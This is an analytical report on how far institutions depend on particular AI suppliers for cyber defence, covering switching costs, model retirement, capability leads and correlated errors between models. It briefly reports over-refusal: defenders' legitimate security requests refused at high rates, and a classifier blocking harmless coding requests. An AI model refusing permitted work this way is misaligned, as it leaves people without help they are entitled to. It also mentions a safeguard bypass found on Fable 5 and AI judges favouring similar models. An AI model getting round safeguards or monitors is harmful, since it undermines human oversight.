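An institution that replaced Claude with GPT-6 Astra but kept OpenHands would go from 36 tasks to 31, or to 38 if it also changed the harness to PI. Each model had only one scored run per task, so the smaller differences may be luck, but Claude's drop from 36 to 19 is too large to be luck. *When Agents Fail* (2026) also reports that changing the harness can reverse the ranking of models.

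The reasons are often mundane mismatches between a model and the software that runs it. Kimi K3, a Chinese model, tended to send an editing command with a required part missing. OpenHands stops a run after repeated identical failures, and it stopped Kimi 48 times for this. PI sets no time limit on commands, so 34 runs hung on a command that never finished. GPT-6 Astra usually set its own time limits and did well in PI. An engineer could fix faults like these in an afternoon once somebody had found them.

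This kind of lock-in may weaken. *Beyond the Model* (2026) found that elaborate harnesses generally add less as models get stronger, so a simple harness that suits many models may be enough in future. In *HarnessNet* (2026), agent software developed with one small model also greatly improved the performance of two others, one of them from a different company, on simulated household tasks. *Towards Identity-Preserving LLM Agents under Model Transition* (2026) reports that swapping among three models changed agents' compliance rates under pressure by only 0.7 to 3.3 points. But the models in Li's experiment were among the strongest available in 2026, and their performance still depended heavily on the choice of harness.

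### Stored memory

An agent that has monitored a network for a year may have notes on which odd-looking traffic is harmless, and its replacement would inherit them. In *Does Your Agent's Memory Survive a Model Upgrade?*, Goyal and Ray (2026) wrote 48 artificial histories and had two small open-weight models, Llama and Qwen, take notes on them. Each model then answered questions from its own notes and from the other's.

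| Who answered | With its own notes | With the other model's notes |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen | 47.2% | 33.9% |
| Llama | 37.6% | 47.5% |

Llama did better with Qwen's notes than with its own. In an earlier check, Qwen's notes kept 85.6% of the facts needed to answer the questions, compared with 64.5% for Llama's. So most of the loss came from what the first model had left out, and very little from the second model's difficulty in reading another model's notes. Swapping the models made almost no difference when they stored facts in a fixed form, like entries in a table. But Goyal and Ray had designed that form for these particular histories, and a real network produces facts that don't fit any existing column.

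Rewriting the notes couldn't bring back missing facts. Qwen could rebuild good notes from the full history in 34 of the 48 cases, at a median cost of about $0.76, while Llama ran out of space every time. An institution that keeps its original logs can therefore repair an agent's memory cheaply, if its new model can read them all. An institution that kept only the old agent's summaries has lost whatever the agent left out. It may also do better to start again without the summaries, since *Learning on the Job* (2026) cites earlier work in which a model did worse with borrowed memory than with none.

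### Tests, and knowing where the old model went wrong

Institutions need to test whether a replacement model is safe, and an average score can hide tasks on which it does worse. In *What Aggregate Scores Miss*, Xu and Wu (2026) put 900 questions to three successive OpenAI models, 50 times each. The average score for following instructions rose by 1.9 points between GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5, but the newer model did reliably worse on 8.3% of those questions, meaning its chance of answering correctly fell by at least 20 points. Across all their comparisons, results reliably improved or worsened on between 12% and 24% of questions. All three models came from one supplier, and switching to another supplier's model could well cause larger changes.

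The people who work with a model also learn its faults. An analyst may know that the old model mistakes the nightly backup for data theft, and ignore that alarm. Some of this knowledge becomes useless with a new model, and some becomes dangerous, because an alarm she has learned to ignore may now be right. No test of the new model alone would reveal this problem. In 2019 Gagan Bansal and colleagues showed in experiments that an update that makes an AI more accurate can make the human and AI perform worse as a team, if the AI's new mistakes don't fit what the person has learned to expect.

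Building a good test suite takes work. Tursio drew 110 questions from real use, sorted them by difficulty and checked them by hand. At Verint, three people marked 146 answers together to check how reliable an automatic grader was. On the company's own questions, the grader they chose passed about 38% of the wrong answers. It also ran on Claude 4 Sonnet, another Anthropic model. An institution that removes a supplier could therefore lose both the model it is testing and the model that grades the tests.

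Unlike most of what people build around a model, tests remain useful after the model is replaced. An institution that has written 110 good questions to test one replacement can reuse most of them for the next.

### When the supplier retires the model

Tursio and Verint had to leave their models because suppliers regularly retire old versions, and a customer who reaches a model over the internet can't keep using it after the shutdown date. Anthropic promises at least 60 days' notice for its public models. OpenAI promises six months for its main models but may give as little as two weeks for previews.

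Kim (2026), in *When the Model Retires*, searched GitHub, where programmers publish code, for changes that moved an application off a retired model. An estimated 82% of these changes came after the shutdown date, typically by more than a month. Some of the applications changed late were idle or had already stopped using the model, but readers who checked a sample classed 40% of the late changes as repairs to a broken service. Some failures were hard to notice, as when an application for identifying dog breeds answered "Golden Retriever" to everything because its code concealed the error. A security program with the same fault might report every day that it had found no threats.

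Late changes were much rarer, at about 13%, when OpenAI gave a year's notice that it would close one of its services. Customers had to rewrite code to leave that service, which may also have led them to plan ahead.

The changes were mostly small. Applications that only sent prompts needed a median of 6 new lines of code, and agents needed 63. Applications whose owners had given a model extra training needed 693, because that training doesn't carry over to another model. Most of the applications were of the simplest kind, while a system like Maven is at the complex end of the range.

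Only 8% of the changes went to a different supplier, and another 16% added a second supplier while keeping the first. The low rate of switching fits the theory of lock-in, but customers may also have been content with the successor their supplier had named, which was nearly always the easiest choice.

### Cheaper switching

Switching models now takes less work, for several reasons. Many programs reach models through a router, a service that accepts requests in a common form and passes them to any of several suppliers. Li and colleagues connected all five of their models through one. Tools are also becoming more standard. In 2024 Anthropic published the Model Context Protocol, a common way to connect models to data and software, and OpenAI and Google adopted it the next year. AI also writes much of the replacement code. In Kim's collection, 43% of the changes credited an AI assistant as co-author.

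None of this guarantees that a new model will behave like the old one. The models in Li's experiment all used the same router, and their ranking still depended on the harness. Kim found that applications with a router or similar layer were about as late to leave retired models as those without. The median fix was 20 lines with such a layer and 8 without, perhaps because larger programs are more likely to have one, although Kim concludes that the layer makes the fix smaller. A customer that sends everything through a router also depends on whoever runs it.

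### Waiting for approval

Accreditation is harder to speed up, because hiring more programmers doesn't make an examiner work faster. Verint considered only models that had passed its internal checks on bias, privacy, licensing and where the data would be held, and many models failed. Government approval for a protected network usually requires more than these checks.

Suppose an agency has 40 workflows built on one model, and each takes one person three weeks to convert. Converting them all would take 120 staff-weeks, or 12 weeks for a team of ten. The agency would then have to wait 26 weeks for accreditation.

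| Plan | Converting | Waiting for approval | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten staff | 12 weeks | 26 weeks | 38 weeks |
| Twenty staff, or AI tools that halve the work | 6 weeks | 26 weeks | 32 weeks |
| Ten staff, with a substitute accredited in advance | 12 weeks | none | 12 weeks |

Doubling the team saves 6 weeks, and early accreditation saves 26. If the examiners agreed to assess the new model while the team was converting workflows, the whole job would take 26 weeks, but they may refuse because they usually want to examine the finished system. These weeks count towards T, the time without protection, only if the agency has to switch off the old model at the start. The Pentagon avoided doing this.

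Accrediting a model in advance also has a drawback. Kim cites reports that suppliers now keep a model available for only 6 to 12 months, so a 26-week approval might use up half of that time or more, unless the agency holds its own copy.

### Four security products

Security products that institutions tried to remove, or had reason to, offer a longer record than AI does.

On 19 July 2024 a faulty update from CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, by Microsoft's estimate, and grounded thousands of flights. Customers had a strong reason to leave, yet in the quarter that ended in October CrowdStrike reported keeping over 97% of its subscription revenue from existing customers, less than half a percentage point below the quarter before. The difficulty of switching probably played a part, because the software runs on every machine an organisation owns. But many customers were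 also in the middle of multi-year contracts, CrowdStrike gave them extra products as compensation, and they could reasonably expect it to be more careful in future. The figure shows that one bad failure may not drive customers away, but it is much weaker evidence of what they would do if they suspected a supplier's intentions.

The US government suspected Kaspersky, a Russian maker of antivirus software. In September 2017 the Department of Homeland Security told civilian agencies to find any Kaspersky products within 30 days and begin removing them within 90. About 15% of the agencies that had reported by November had found some. Antivirus software is fairly easy to replace because few other programs rely on it, and a chatbot in a browser window is about as easy. In 2024, after the government banned sales to everyone in the United States, Kaspersky moved many home users to another company's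 product by remote update, and some were alarmed to find an unfamiliar program on their computers. Finding every copy of Kaspersky's code was harder, because other companies had built it into their own products. An institution that bans an AI model could have the same trouble finding every copy.

Removing Huawei's equipment from American telephone networks took far longer. In March 2020 Congress passed a law to pay small carriers, many of them rural, to replace equipment from Huawei and ZTE, another Chinese company. Congress provided $1.9 billion, but in 2022 the Federal Communications Commission put the eligible costs at $4.98 billion, and Congress didn't authorise the rest until December 2024. Carriers were supposed to finish within a year of their first payment, but the commission kept extending the deadline, and some were still at work in 2025. Their crews had to climb towers and replace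 radios while keeping the phones working, which nobody has to do for a language model. But the funding shortfall also caused much of the delay. A government that orders an AI system removed without paying for its replacement might well wait years too, even if the engineering is easy.

New York's police department had a problem more like the one with stored memory. It had used Palantir's software for several years when it decided to move to Cobalt, a system it had built with IBM. William Alden of *BuzzFeed News* reported in June 2017 that the department and Palantir were arguing over the analysis officers had produced in the software. The police already had their original data, but they also wanted the connections their analysts had drawn between people, cars and crimes, in a form that Cobalt could read. Palantir said that a full translation would reveal its intellectual property. The department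 could leave because it had a substitute ready, and Alden's report doesn't suggest that it considered staying because of the old files. It could have avoided much of the argument by settling the export format when it signed the contract.

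## Can a lead in capability make one AI supplier indispensable?

New York's police could leave Palantir because they had built a system that did much the same job. Leaving is harder for a customer whose best substitute is clearly worse. An office can usually put up with a slightly worse product, but a security team may not be able to, because the defences it needs depend on how capable its attackers are.

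### When second best is good enough

If a company switches to a model that writes meeting summaries 10% less well, it gets slightly worse summaries, and nobody searches them for mistakes to exploit. The same drop can do more harm in security. Suppose attackers have a model that can find 40 flaws in the company's software. The company's old model would have found all 40, but its new one finds only 36. The attackers could use any one of the other four to break in.

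The result changes if the attackers have a weaker model. If their model finds only the 20 easiest flaws, and the company's new model finds those too, the company is almost as safe as it was before the switch. A defender has to be ahead of its attackers, whose model may be far behind the best in the world.

Being ahead is partly a matter of timing. When a supplier releases a model that finds a new kind of flaw, customers of a rival have to wait for the rival to catch up. Then programmers have to write patches and users have to install them. Attackers also have to wait, until they can get an equally good model. The rival's customers stay ahead if:

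rival's lag + repair time < attackers' lag

Anthropic reports that a patch takes two weeks to write on average, and Verizon reports that organisations take a median of 43 days to finish fixing a flaw, which makes about two months in total. If attackers are four months behind the leading supplier, a rival can therefore be about two months behind it and still protect its customers. However, many users take far longer than the median. The estimate also leaves out attackers who may have almost no lag because they steal the best model, trick it into helping them, or work for a government that has trained its own.

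Many attacks don't involve new kinds of flaw. O'Connor and Roccia, in *Mythos*, an article for the SANS Institute, told security teams that they could already do what people were panicking about, and that they should think about their workflow instead of the model. SANS sells training, so it benefits if people believe this. But Britain's NCSC took a similar position in December 2026, after much stronger models had appeared. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities* reports that Peter Haigh, the NCSC's deputy chief technology officer, repeated the usual advice to expose fewer systems and patch faster, though he now wanted flaws fixed within hours. An institution that hasn't followed this advice would probably gain more from doing so than from a better model.

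The best model matters most to people who look for flaws that nobody has found yet. They include the makers of widely used software, large banks that write much of their own, and spy agencies.

### The NSA and Mythos

The National Security Agency (NSA) spies on foreign networks and protects the US government's most secret ones. In spring 2026, while its parent, the Defense Department, was removing Claude, Axios' *Scoop* cited two unnamed sources saying the NSA was using Mythos Preview. One of them said the model was also being used elsewhere in the department.

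Axios could not establish how the NSA was using Mythos. Other organisations mostly used it to look for flaws in their own systems. Anthropic and the Pentagon declined to comment, and the NSA did not respond. Reuters repeated the report in *National Security Agency is using Anthropic's Mythos despite blacklist, Axios reports* but could not immediately verify it.

The NSA probably had the model. Nobody denied the report, and an administration official said in Axios' *Trump officials negotiating access to Anthropic's Mythos despite blacklist* that all the intelligence agencies used Anthropic. Some caution is warranted because Axios noted that some officials wanted the quarrel to end so they could use the company's tools, and a story like this helped their case. The department's six-month phase-out does not explain the NSA's use well, because it gave offices time to stop using tools they already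 had, and Mythos Preview came out after the phase-out had begun.

Access to a model is weaker evidence of dependence on it than it may seem. An agency that hunts for software flaws would want to examine any model that finds them so well, if only to learn what other countries will soon be able to do. A second official told Axios that the government had a responsibility to evaluate every model. The NSA also attacks foreign networks, and an attacker can use a flaw only until someone fixes it. A lead of a few weeks could therefore matter a great deal to the NSA even when an ordinary defender could wait.

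### Who else could use Mythos

Anthropic chose the first users itself. According to GARP, a professional association for risk managers, the launch partners included Amazon Web Services, the bank JPMorgan Chase and the chipmaker Nvidia, and more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also got access. Harris and Cho's *US Federal Government And Anthropic*, an analysis for Congress, put the total at about 50. Axios reported around 40, of which Anthropic had named 12. The NSA's British counterparts said they had access through AISI.

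Several US agencies asked to join. The Energy and Treasury departments help protect the electricity grid and the financial system, and Mythos could have helped them identify vulnerable companies and local governments. One official told Axios that the Energy Department worried about Chinese attacks on the grid and had no reason to care about Anthropic's limits on military use. Another official accused Anthropic of using "fear tactics" to win allies in the government.

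Banks that were not on the list still benefited from repairs to shared software, but nobody else was going to search those banks' own code. In early June, Anthropic added about 150 organisations in more than fifteen countries to the programme, and it now offers a later version of the model to vetted security teams, according to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*.

Microsoft was one of the partners, but InfoQ (2026) reports that in June the company stopped offering its own staff Fable 5, a new model and Anthropic's strongest public one. Anthropic insisted on keeping data from Fable's users for 30 days, which Microsoft's internal rules did not allow. Microsoft kept selling the model to customers, but evidently thought its own staff could manage without it.

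### Eighteen days in June

On 9 June 2026 Anthropic released one new model in two forms. Mythos 5 had few safeguards and went to a small group of partners. Fable 5, the public form, came with classifiers, smaller AI systems that block dangerous requests. Three days later the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to get a licence before giving any foreign person access to either form. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), a law firm's briefing, calls the step unprecedented because the department had not previously treated remote use of software as an export.

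The order applied to foreigners inside the United States, including Anthropic's own employees. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company could not reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it switched off both models for everyone.

The government acted after Amazon researchers reported a way around Fable 5's safeguards. Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are the same model underneath, so a good enough trick might have given the public Mythos's hacking abilities. Mayer Brown thought the government's concern about foreign military intelligence had some factual basis. Anthropic replied that this trick had released only routine abilities. In its own tests, Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and the Chinese open-weight model Kimi K2.7 found the same flaws. The report also included code to exploit one flaw, and every model Anthropic tried could write such code, even the small Claude Haiku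 4.5. Anthropic was defending its own product, but the order gave no details that would allow a comparison with the government's evidence.

The order angered security companies. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic's AI Model Suspension Vexes Its Cyber, Tech Customers* (2026) quotes a letter in which more than a hundred executives, from firms including Adobe, Zoom and Google, told the government that it had "taken the best models away from defenders". Camille Stewart Gloster, a former deputy national cyber director, said that the order shortened the already short time defenders had to prepare before attackers learned to use such models.

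Defenders could still use nearly everything they had used the week before. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) said all its other models would stay available. That should have included Mythos Preview, although Gloster spoke as if companies had lost it too. Defenders could also buy access to OpenAI's GPT-5.5.

On 26 June the Commerce Department restored access to Mythos 5 for some trusted partners. Engadget's *Anthropic gets US government's permission to redeploy its Mythos cybersecurity AI model* repeats a report that these were more than 100 American companies and agencies. The department lifted all the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 became available again the next day. Anthropic was then still arranging access to Mythos 5 for its remaining partners, including those abroad.

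The suspension probably did little harm. Partners had used Mythos 5 for only three days when they lost it, so few can have built much around it. Programmers still had a backlog of known flaws to repair. Fable 5's users lost a good programming assistant, but its safeguards had already blocked much of the security work that made Mythos special. When Fable 5 returned, it was slightly less useful because Anthropic's new classifier blocked more harmless coding requests. A six-month suspension would have been much more serious, particularly if attackers had caught up in that time.

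In June 2026, an institution that distrusted one of the two leading suppliers of models for this work could have switched to the other, but both were subject to the US government's control. The German broadcaster DW reported that the government had asked OpenAI, too, to limit its newest model, GPT-5.6, to vetted partners at first.

### How long a lead lasts

Mythos Preview's lead was brief. Within weeks, GPT-5.5 also completed The Last Ones, AISI's 32-step simulated attack. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reports AISI's conclusion that recent gains were not limited to one family of models.

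A newer version of Mythos Preview then completed the simulation in 6 of 10 attempts, while the earlier version and GPT-5.5 each completed it in 3 of 10, according to *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts*. Ten attempts are too few to measure this difference well, because two models that each succeed 45% of the time would differ by three or more successes about a quarter of the time. The new Mythos was probably somewhat better, though, since it also completed a simulated attack on industrial machinery, which no earlier model had done.

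At the end of June, Anthropic still claimed that Mythos 5 was better than any other model at finding and exploiting flaws. On 3 September, OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra and claimed the lead in cybersecurity. If both companies were right, the lead passed from Anthropic to OpenAI in about two months.

The best outside evidence on Astra comes from AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy*, published on 1 December 2026. Zero Energy is a simulated company network that is much better protected than the one in The Last Ones, and its builders did not plant a way in. A model must obtain the scrambled password of an administrator in the research department. GPT-6 Astra did so in all 11 of its completed runs, and GPT-6.2 Astra, an update from mid-November, in all 12. GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI's model from July, failed every time. AISI had expected no public model to succeed in 2026, according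 to Diario TI's *GPT-6.2 Astra supera la prueba de ciberataque más difícil del Reino Unido*.

Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) lists several ways the test was easier than a real attack. Nobody was watching the network, one important Windows protection was off, and a badly configured router let the models reach internal servers too easily. AISI had also turned off the models' safeguards. Haigh said the result did not prove AI could break into any well-protected organisation, but he thought the newest models could perhaps break into some British ones without human help.

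GPT-5.6 Sol always failed the Zero Energy task, but GPT-6 Astra, released about two months later, always succeeded, which shows how much difference such a short gap can make. The result does not prove that OpenAI leads Anthropic, because AISI has not yet published results for other companies' models. On easier tasks, Sol and Astra were nearly equal. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, an evaluation by the security company Irregular, gives Sol 94% and Astra 100% on simulated network attacks, and about 50% each on evading detection. Irregular also found that Astra could not successfully attack fully hardened targets.

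Work on Firefox also suggests that a newer model can find many flaws that an older one missed. According to The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI opens GPT-6 Cyber to Daybreak Red customers*, OpenAI said in November that its new model GPT-6 Cyber had found at least 81 more flaws, months after Mozilla fixed the 271 found by Mythos Preview. Some of these may be in code Mozilla wrote in between, but an institution clearly can't rely on a single search with the best model of the day.

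### How far behind attackers are

Attackers can download open-weight models and remove their safeguards, so these models' lag behind the frontier gives a rough idea of how long defenders have to prepare. In July 2026, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* estimated this lag at 4 to 7 months, down from 6 to 10 months through most of 2025. AISI tested two Chinese models on 70 short tasks and on simulated attacks such as The Last Ones. It then compared each model's release date with that of an earlier closed model (one whose developer keeps the parameters private) that had done about as well.

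| Open-weight model | Test | Closed model with a similar result | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | Short tasks | Claude Opus 4.6 | 4 months |
| GLM-5.2 | Simulated attacks | Claude Opus 4.5 | Just under 7 months |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | Short tasks | Claude Opus 4.5 | 5 months |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | The Last Ones | None; it did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5 | More than 7 months |

If attackers are 4 to 7 months behind the leader and repairs take two months, a rival could be two to five months behind the leader and still protect its customers. GPT-5.5 was only weeks behind Mythos Preview. On these figures, most defenders could have switched from Anthropic to OpenAI in the spring without letting attackers overtake them.

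AISI pointed out a weakness in the estimate. It measures how long open-weight models took to match older closed models, before the big jump that came with Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5. Open-weight models may take longer to repeat that jump. Later in July, British and American government testers found that Kimi K3, a new Chinese model, scored 32.2% overall, against an average of 76.2% for the top US models (Shen, 2026, *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*). NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) explains that one of the tests measured whether a model could turn a known flaw into a complete working attack. Haigh expects that during 2027 open-weight models will reach the level Astra showed on Zero Energy, which would be between 4 and 16 months after Astra's release.

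Open-weight models are a much weaker substitute when defenders need to find new flaws before attackers do. Attackers get these models on the same day as defenders, which leaves no time for repairs. The models can still be very useful for reading alerts or checking for known mistakes, and they cost less. AISI estimated that a long simulated attack cost $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, compared with about $85 for the two Claude Opus models.

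### Access to Astra

The public version of GPT-6 Astra refuses many security requests, so paying customers do not get the model that AISI tested. OpenAI had warned in August that Astra might reach the "Critical" level in its safety rules, which covers models that can, for example, find unknown flaws in many well-protected real systems and write working attacks on them without human help. OpenAI reported that in its tests of attempts to trick its models, Astra refused 91.5% of forbidden requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

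Defenders run into these refusals too, because a request to find a flaw looks much the same whether the person wants to fix it or exploit it. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reported in August that many defenders faced high refusal rates across the leading models. OpenAI addresses this with a two-level programme called Daybreak. It describes Daybreak Blue as access to its general models with safeguards adjusted for approved defensive work, while Daybreak Red gives approved customers models trained specially for cybersecurity.

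GPT-6 Cyber went first to a limited number of Daybreak Red customers on 5 November. OpenAI says it does better than Astra on most security tasks, even those Astra does not refuse. According to The Vanguard USA, some researchers complained that the limits on Daybreak Blue put them at a disadvantage against attackers who use open-weight models with the safeguards removed. Their complaint is reasonable, because a model that refuses a task is no better at it than a much older one. How far a defender lags therefore depends on both the model it has bought and what the supplier lets it do with that model.

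OpenAI wants more of these customers and has promised defenders $1 billion in subsidised access, training and technical help. This may help electricity and water companies that could not otherwise afford it. It also resembles the $1 chatbot offers to federal agencies in 2025.

### Replacing one supplier, needing one of a few

The lead in capability changes hands often enough that no supplier has been indispensable to ordinary defenders for long. When Anthropic was ahead, OpenAI was close behind, and OpenAI may have been ahead a few months later. The NSA may be an exception if it uses Mythos to find flaws before anyone else does.

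Doing without all the leading suppliers is much harder than doing without one. AISI says closed models have consistently been the most capable in its cyber tests, and The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026) quotes its view that there is no evidence progress will slow down. If progress doesn't slow, a defender that stops buying new models may fall behind its attackers within a year. It can choose between Anthropic, OpenAI and perhaps one or two others, but each of these companies can set conditions on who may use its best models and for what.

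Frequent changes in the lead are also of little use to a customer that switches slowly. The Pentagon took about seven months to replace Claude, while GPT-6 Astra came out only five months after Mythos Preview. An institution that always tried to switch to the leading supplier would often finish after another had taken the lead. It would usually do better to stay with a supplier it trusts, as long as that supplier keeps within about two months of the best. If it trusts none of the suppliers that close to the best, it has no comparable model to move to.

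## Does keeping several AI models reduce the dependence?

A customer can replace one AI model with another when it needs to, keep a tested standby, or run several models at once.

| Arrangement | What the customer can then do without | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Replacing one model with another | Any one model, and any one supplier if there is enough time | The whole switching cost, plus a gap in protection if the old model stops first |
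| Keeping a tested standby | Any one model or supplier, at short notice | Approving, testing and practising with a model that does little work |
| Running several at once | Any one model or supplier, almost immediately | A bill for each model, and more false alarms |

None of the three frees the customer from an integrator whose platform runs all the models, or from needing AI in general.

Running several models at once may also help, because one might catch an attack that another misses. Rulers who kept several armed forces hoped for something similar.

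### Rulers who divided their armies

Political scientists call this practice counterbalancing. Erica De Bruin describes it in Hamilton College's *De Bruin Book Addresses Hot Topic* as dividing the state's armed power among competing organisations. Besides the regular army, the ruler builds up a presidential guard, a militarised police force or a militia. This force takes no orders from the generals and has access to the places that plotters would try to seize.

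Kenya had such a force in August 1982, when members of the air force took over the radio station in Nairobi and announced that they had overthrown President Daniel arap Moi. Loyal soldiers and paramilitary police put down the revolt within a day or so.

De Bruin (2021) explains in *6+1 Questions* that she used more than 2,200 sources to record the security forces of 110 countries over fifty years. Unlike many earlier studies, hers included rulers who fell as well as those who survived. De Bruin (2018) found in *Preventing Coups d’état* that coup attempts were less likely to succeed against rulers who counterbalanced. Nearly half of all coup attempts succeed, according to *#Reviewing How to Prevent Coups d’État*, The Strategy Bridge's review of her later book.

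She also examined 16 attempts in detail, 12 of which had failed. A second force helped mostly because its members could expect a new regime to demote or disband them, which gave them a reason to fight. Making it harder for plotters to coordinate mattered less.

Counterbalancing did not make coup attempts rarer, and the risk of one rose in the year after a ruler created a new force. In Ghana, army officers resented the presidential guard that Kwame Nkrumah had built up, and they overthrew him in 1966. But De Bruin could not rule out that rulers create new forces because they already expect a coup. The risk rose after rulers set up militias or intelligence services, while presidential guards and militarised police had no statistically significant effect.

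Whether a ruler gains overall depends on the size of both effects. Suppose, with invented numbers, that he faces a 10% chance of a coup attempt each year and that half of attempts succeed, so his yearly risk of losing power is 5%. He creates a second force that cuts the success rate to 30% but doubles the chance of an attempt for one year. His risk rises to 6% in that year and then falls to 3% in each later year. By the end of the second year, his cumulative risk is lower than it would have been without the second force.

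Some researchers doubt that the benefit is large. In a review of De Bruin's book, Gutmann wrote that his own research had left him unimpressed with counterbalancing as a way to prevent coups, and that he wanted to see whether her results would hold with other measures of it. Albrecht found in *The Myth of Coup-proofing* that coups in the Middle East and North Africa became less common between 1950 and 2013, but that a ruler's risk of falling to one at some point during his time in office stayed the same, even where he had taken precautions. This is limited evidence against counterbalancing, because rulers also took other precautions and those in most danger probably took the most.

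A divided army also fights less well. Powell (2014), in *Regime Vulnerability and the Diversionary Threat of Force*, argues that counterbalancing takes resources from the regular forces and makes it harder for the parts of the military to work together. Having two armed forces can also turn a coup attempt into a civil war. In the Dominican Republic, plotters took power without bloodshed in 1963, but the 1965 attempt led to a civil war.

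The second force may itself turn on the ruler. In *If You'll Be My Bodyguard*, Matthews (2025) studied 387 coup attempts between 1950 and 2017 and found that they were significantly more likely to succeed if the plotters captured the leader. A presidential guard is equally well placed to prevent such a capture or to carry it out, as Bazoum's guards did in Niger.

A second AI supplier is in some ways like a second armed force, because it wants the first one's work. Adding one is much less likely to provoke a crisis, since the first supplier will probably respond by offering a discount. But counterbalancing works mainly because the second force has something to lose if the first one wins, as the Kenyan police did against the air force. A second model has no such stake, so it improves security only if it detects attacks that the first one misses.

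### How much a second model helps

If two models each miss 5% of attacks and their misses are independent, 5% of 5%, or 0.25%, of attacks will get past both. An institution that ran both models would then let through 25 attacks in 10,000, instead of 500 with only one.

Different systems often fail on the same cases, which is called correlated failure. The correlation, ρ (the Greek letter rho), measures how far this goes. Let p be the share of attacks that each model misses. By chance alone, both would miss p². The most they could both miss is p, which happens if they always fail together, so the excess over chance can be at most p − p², or p(1 − p). ρ is the actual excess as a fraction of that maximum. Rearranging gives:

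P(both miss) = p² + ρp(1 − p)

With p = 0.05 and ρ = 0.6, this is 0.0025 + 0.6 × 0.0475 = 0.031, or about 3.1%.

| Correlation | Share of attacks that both miss | Attacks missed in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.25% | 25 |
| 0.2 | 1.2% | 120 |
| 0.6 | 3.1% | 310 |
| 1 | 5% | 500 |

At a correlation of 0.6, the second model is still useful because it stops 190 of the 500 attacks that the first would have let through. But the other 310 get past both models, about twelve times the 25 that an institution would expect if it assumed the models' errors were independent.

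The institution also gets more false alarms if it investigates every alert from either model. Suppose each model wrongly flags 1% of a million harmless events a day. One model produces 10,000 false alarms, two independent models produce 19,900, and two whose false alarms have a correlation of 0.6 produce about 14,000. A second model similar to the first therefore adds less work but also less protection.

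### Do models make the same mistakes?

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers that hundreds of models gave to multiple-choice questions. For each pair of models, the paper counted how often the two chose the same wrong answer when both were wrong.

| Collection of answers | Models | Questions | Same wrong answer | Expected by chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
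| Helm | 71 | 14,042 | 60% | 33% |
| HuggingFace | 349 | 12,032 | 42% | 13% |

The 60% in this table is how often two models give the same wrong answer when both fail, which is different from the ρ of 0.6 in the formula. A security team mainly needs to know how often both fail. If two models miss a break-in, it hardly matters that one took it for a backup and the other for a software update. But models that pick the same wrong answer so often probably do so for a common reason, which is likely to make them fail together as well.

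Models from the same company agreed on wrong answers more often, by about 7 percentage points in the HuggingFace collection and 2 in Helm. More accurate models also agreed more, even when they came from different companies and had different designs. In one odd case, a model from Google and one from the company Writer gave the same wrong answer to 99.87% of the questions they both missed, though Kim and colleagues knew of no public connection between them.

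They also simulated a job market in which 20 firms each used a randomly chosen model to rank applicants and interviewed the top quarter. About 20% of applicants got no interview, compared with about 0.3% if the rankings had been independent. Some of those applicants were presumably unsuitable for the job, so not all of the agreement between models was error. But the result shows that firms can end up with similar rankings even when each chooses its model separately.

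Accurate models get the same questions right, so they look alike even if their mistakes are unrelated. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) corrects for this, starting from an older measure called error consistency. Two independent models that are each 90% accurate will both be right on 81% of questions and both be wrong on 1%, so their results will match 82% of the time by chance. If the results of two models with that accuracy match 91% of the time, which is halfway from 82% to 100%, their error consistency is 0.5. When two models are equally accurate, as here, error consistency equals ρ.

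Goel and colleagues refined the measure to count two different wrong answers as a disagreement and to account for the probability each model gave each answer. They then sorted 130 models into five bands by accuracy and compared each model only with models in its band from other developers. Mistakes were more alike among the more accurate models. Similarity rose only slightly with question difficulty, so this pattern is probably not just a result of good models missing only the hard questions.

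The result also matters for institutions that use one model to check another. In the same study, nine models that judged other models' answers gave higher marks to models whose mistakes resembled their own, even after the researchers controlled for accuracy. For example, one of Alibaba's Qwen models marked 71% of a smaller Qwen model's answers correct and 67% of a Llama model's, although the Llama model was more accurate.

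These experiments used multiple-choice questions and models that are now old, but studies from 2026 found similar results with newer models and other tasks. *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* is the most relevant to security because it concerns software. It tested programs that twelve models wrote for 224 problems in five programming languages. The programs often failed on the same inputs even when their code looked quite different. Taking the majority result of several programs reduced failures by less than half as much as it would have if the programs failed independently, and no combination did better than the best single model. Mixing models helped more than asking one model repeatedly, and rewording the prompt made almost no difference.

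*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) tested 15 models on legal questions. The majority answer was right 84.3% of the time, and the best single model 90.5%. The models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average. The majority did worse than the best model partly because weaker models outvoted it. But if 15 models were each right 80% of the time and failed independently, their majority would be right on more than 99% of questions, so these models must share many mistakes.

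Voting is probably the wrong way to combine security models anyway, because two models that miss an attack outvote one that detects it. A team could instead investigate whatever any model flags. At least one of the 15 models was right on 98.4% of the Colombian questions, but this is poor evidence that the models have different knowledge, because 15 random guesses would include a right answer 98.7% of the time if each question had four options.

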